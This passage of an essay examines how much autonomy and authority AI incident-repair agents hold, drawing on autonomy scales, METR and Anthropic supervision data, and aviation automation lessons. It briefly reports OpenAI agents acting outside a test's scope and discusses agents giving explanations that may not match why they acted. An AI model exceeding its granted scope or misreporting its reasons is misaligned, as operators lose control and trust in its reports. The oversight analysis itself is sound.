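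An operator could easily misjudge this authority. Review mode covers changes to the customer's Azure services, but the agent can still send emails and post messages without approval unless the customer adds other controls. The agent-wide setting defaults to review mode, but a new incident-handling plan defaults to autonomous mode, even though Microsoft recommends review mode for incidents in live services. A Reader-level agent can also make changes if an administrator lends it the necessary permissions for one operation.

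The agent's autonomy varies from one job to the next. An engineer who asks why payments are slow may be reading the answer within minutes. An alert can also start the agent at night. If the plan requires approval, the shop may then stay offline until an administrator wakes up. Microsoft lets first responders request actions but not approve them, so even an engineer who is awake and understands the fault may have to wait. If the plan does not require approval, the agent acts on it at once, even though somebody may have written it months earlier for a different version of the software.

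A software agent's complexity is harder to describe than an autopilot's. A manual can in principle list an autopilot's modes and the conditions that change them, but no such list exists for a language model, whose behaviour comes from training. Microsoft presents the agent's flexibility as an advantage over fixed scripts, because the agent may respond to the same symptom with a restart in one case and extra computing capacity in another. Choosing the action case by case may produce a better repair, but the operator can no longer predict the action from the symptom.

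Heymann and Degani's method needs a diagram of the machine's states, and nobody can draw one for a whole language model. But designers could draw one for the software around the model and use it to check, for example, that the agent can never change the payment service while its display reads "waiting for approval". They can also narrow what the model has to decide by giving it written procedures to follow. In one test that Zhao and colleagues report, an agent with such procedures located 64% of faults, compared with about 36% for an agent without them.

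The agent's tools couple it to systems outside the shop. In one example from *UndoBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents, a payment company charges a customer but its reply gets lost. The agent sees only that the request timed out. If it tries again, the customer may pay twice, so it must first check whether the charge went through. The benchmark has 36 workflows and 36 faults, and it measures recovery separately because an agent that can complete a task normally may not cope when something fails halfway.

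Other agents add more links. A second agent that cuts costs might remove servers the repair agent just added. If several agents check one another's diagnoses but share a false assumption, their agreement is no better evidence than the matching positions on the Royal Majesty. An agent can also spread the effects of bad data through its actions, much as automation did when it removed healthy equipment during the AWS outage.

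### Whether autonomy is a kind of authority

Zhao and colleagues treat autonomy as a matter of authority. They rank a system by the strongest action it performs without a new human decision:

- Level 0 scores or ranks data that someone supplies.
- Level 1 recommends a diagnosis or a repair.
- Level 2 chooses its own queries but changes nothing.
- Level 3 prepares an action or carries it out after a person explicitly approves it.
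- Level 4 investigates and carries out reversible actions that people have approved in advance.

They applied the scale to 22 systems that use language models, judging each by what it did in researchers' evaluations. Fourteen were at level 1, six at level 2, none at level 3 and two at level 4. One of the two at level 4, Nissist, carries out the repairs its software supports and passes the rest to engineers. Its developers tested it with 20 engineers and five incidents. The other, STRATUS, can undo its own changes, but the evidence for it comes from test environments. No controlled comparison has shown that either system improves the running of a live service.

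These counts describe published research and may understate what companies already use. Microsoft's product, for instance, offers an autonomous mode. But the counts show that little public evidence supports letting such agents make changes.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user. Its five levels are based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper distinguishes autonomy from agency, which in practice depends largely on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator may run unsupervised all day, while one with many powerful tools may often stop to consult its user.

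Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, add a five-level scale for agency that runs from reasoning about supplied text, through read-only access to outside sources, to actions that are hard to undo, such as payments. They point out that human approval does not make an action easier to reverse.

The next table places four versions of the repair agent on these scales. The placements are judgements based on the published definitions.

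| Version of the agent | Strongest action without a new decision | User's role | Reach of its actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads logs for five minutes when an engineer asks | Level 2 | Level 1: operator | Level 3: reads only |
| Reads logs for months and posts reports | Level 2 | Level 5: observer | Level 3: reads only |
| Restarts one test server whenever its memory is full | Level 4 | Level 5: observer | Level 4: easy to undo |
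| Permanently deletes old customer records after an engineer approves | Level 3 | Level 4: approver | Level 5: costly to undo |

Ranking by the strongest action does not distinguish between the first two versions. The engineer who asked a question will notice if no answer comes, but nobody may notice for weeks that the long-running agent has missed a fault. The scale also ranks the test-server agent above the one that deletes records, which makes sense if the engineer examines each deletion but not if she approves them without reading.

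Ranking agents by the user's role does not show what they can damage. The agent that posts reports and the one that restarts a server are both at level 5, although only the second can change anything. Adding the scale for reach separates them. But none of the three scales measures coupling, such as the database that the test server shares with the live shop.

Approval rules fall partly under authority and partly under autonomy, because they limit what the agent may do and also interrupt its run. Zhao and colleagues count them under authority, while Feng and colleagues count them under autonomy, much as Lee and Seppelt did. A company deciding what evidence to demand before an agent may change a live service can reasonably count them under authority. If it is deciding who should watch the agent and how often, it needs to consider separately how long the agent runs.

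The same level name can mean different things in different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a collection of such scales, includes one in which the "consultant" is the AI and another in which it is the user. A reader who knows only that an agent works at the consultant level cannot tell whether the agent gives advice or receives it.

Safin and Balta argue that autonomy and agency limit each other in practice. A person has fewer chances to correct an agent that runs alone, so its actions should have less reach unless it is very reliable. They suggest two ways to involve people again. A checkpoint always stops the agent at a fixed step, whereas escalation lets the agent stop when it judges that it should not continue. Escalation saves people time, but it depends on the agent recognising its own limits, which Olson found machines did badly. Safin and Balta illustrate their scheme with examples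 from public administration but do not test whether it prevents errors.

### Capability, run time and granted scope

People also use "autonomous" to mean that an agent can do long tasks. The best-known measure of this is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites a horizon of nearly five hours for the company's Claude Opus 4.5. In May 2026 METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for a newer Anthropic model.

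People leave agents to run for much shorter periods. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code, its programming agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly.

These figures measure different things. A model might take twenty minutes to finish a task that would take a person five hours, and METR's tests have no interruptions from users and no real consequences. Anthropic accepts this but still concludes that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. It points out that the longest runs grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model. Among its own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session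 fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

This evidence suggests that agents could often run for longer, but it does not show how long an operator can safely leave one alone. A model with a five-hour horizon fails at about half of tasks that long, and the horizon does not measure how harmful those failures are. The repair agent's neglect time could therefore be much shorter than its horizon. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, so it benefits if people let the agent do more.

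Scope is what the agent has permission to do, and it need not follow from the other two. A crude script may have permission to delete a database that a very capable agent can only read. An agent does not always stay within its scope. In August 2026, OpenAI and METR each reported that OpenAI's agents had acted outside the scope of a test.

### How users supervise a coding agent

Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the setting. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupt it more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users. Users seem to move from management by consent towards management by exception as they gain experience.

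Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. They may be, but experienced users may also interrupt because they attempt harder tasks, or because an agent that acts without approval leaves more to correct afterwards. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many mistakes users missed. To measure that, researchers would have to plant errors and see who catches them, as Olson and Sarter did with pilots.

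Checking every action an agent takes soon becomes impractical. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, reports that each instruction leads to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. At ten seconds per approval, a hundred actions would take nearly 17 minutes to review. Feng and colleagues worry that users in this position will approve actions without thinking.

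The agent can also stop itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it asked more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic could not establish whether it asked at the right moments, and some questions may have been unnecessary.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% of the actions appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic found that it often reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is best read as an upper limit.

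### Whether the lessons of aviation carry over

In his December 2025 talk on AI agents, Woods argues that the problems of cockpit automation are returning on a larger scale. People delegate more authority to software as it becomes more capable, so its mistakes have larger consequences. Modern services also have many layers of people and programs that depend on one another, so he sees coordination as the central difficulty. He wants developers to test how well groups of agents and people cope with disruptions and resume work afterwards.

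One theme he draws from the eighteen aviation events is that people need new kinds of information when they monitor automation that monitors other automation. This applies to the repair agent. If the agent restarts the payment service every hour, customers may notice nothing while the faulty release stays in place. A display that reads "payments normal" would be accurate but would hide the problem, whereas "payments normal after nine restarts" would give the engineer a reason to investigate. The restarts resemble the behavior of the autopilot on China Airlines flight 006, which held the wings level while it used up its available control.

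The operators are harder to compare, because airline pilots have licences and train on each type of aircraft, whereas anyone with an account can start a coding agent. Even so, formal training in programming seems to matter less than one might expect. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%, counting only successes backed by evidence such as passing tests or saved work.

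Knowledge of the specific task mattered more. Users rated as novices by Anthropic's classifier met the strict measure in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or better. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for the others. This fits Bainbridge's argument that operators need to know what to look for. However, Claude rated both expertise and success, and a user may look more expert because the session is going well.

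The findings also come from programming, where people can usually test the result before anyone relies on it. An engineer who lets an agent change a live payment service has less opportunity to test the change first. The data therefore provide little evidence of how an untrained operator would handle an agent that was making an outage worse.

Unlike autopilots, agents can answer questions. An engineer can ask in ordinary language what the agent is doing, why, and what it will do next, and can redirect it with a sentence instead of searching through pages on a small screen. This could greatly improve both observability and directability.

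The answers deserve different amounts of trust. The engineer can check what the agent did against a log of its commands, and can compare its stated next step with what it then does. The reason it gives is harder to check, because the model generates it as new text, which may not describe what led to the action. Suppose the agent follows an outdated repair guide and restarts the payment service, but says it did so because memory use was high. Even if memory use was high, the engineer will not learn from this explanation that the guide needs replacing.

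An agent can also locate a fault correctly but be wrong about how it arose. In one benchmark that Zhao and colleagues cite, systems named the correct service in 76% of cases, gave a verified path from cause to symptom in 61.5%, and found the complete set of causes in 20.7%. An engineer who checked only the name of the service would have missed many of the errors. These figures cover explanations of the fault, not the agent's reasons for acting.

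Zhao and colleagues recommend linking each claim to the record behind it and keeping facts, inferences and recommendations separate. The links give the engineer something to check besides the agent's own account. They would also help the people whom EU law will require to understand the limits of high-risk AI systems. However, they do not guarantee better decisions, since highlighting the relevant data did not significantly help the nurses in Woods and colleagues' experiment.
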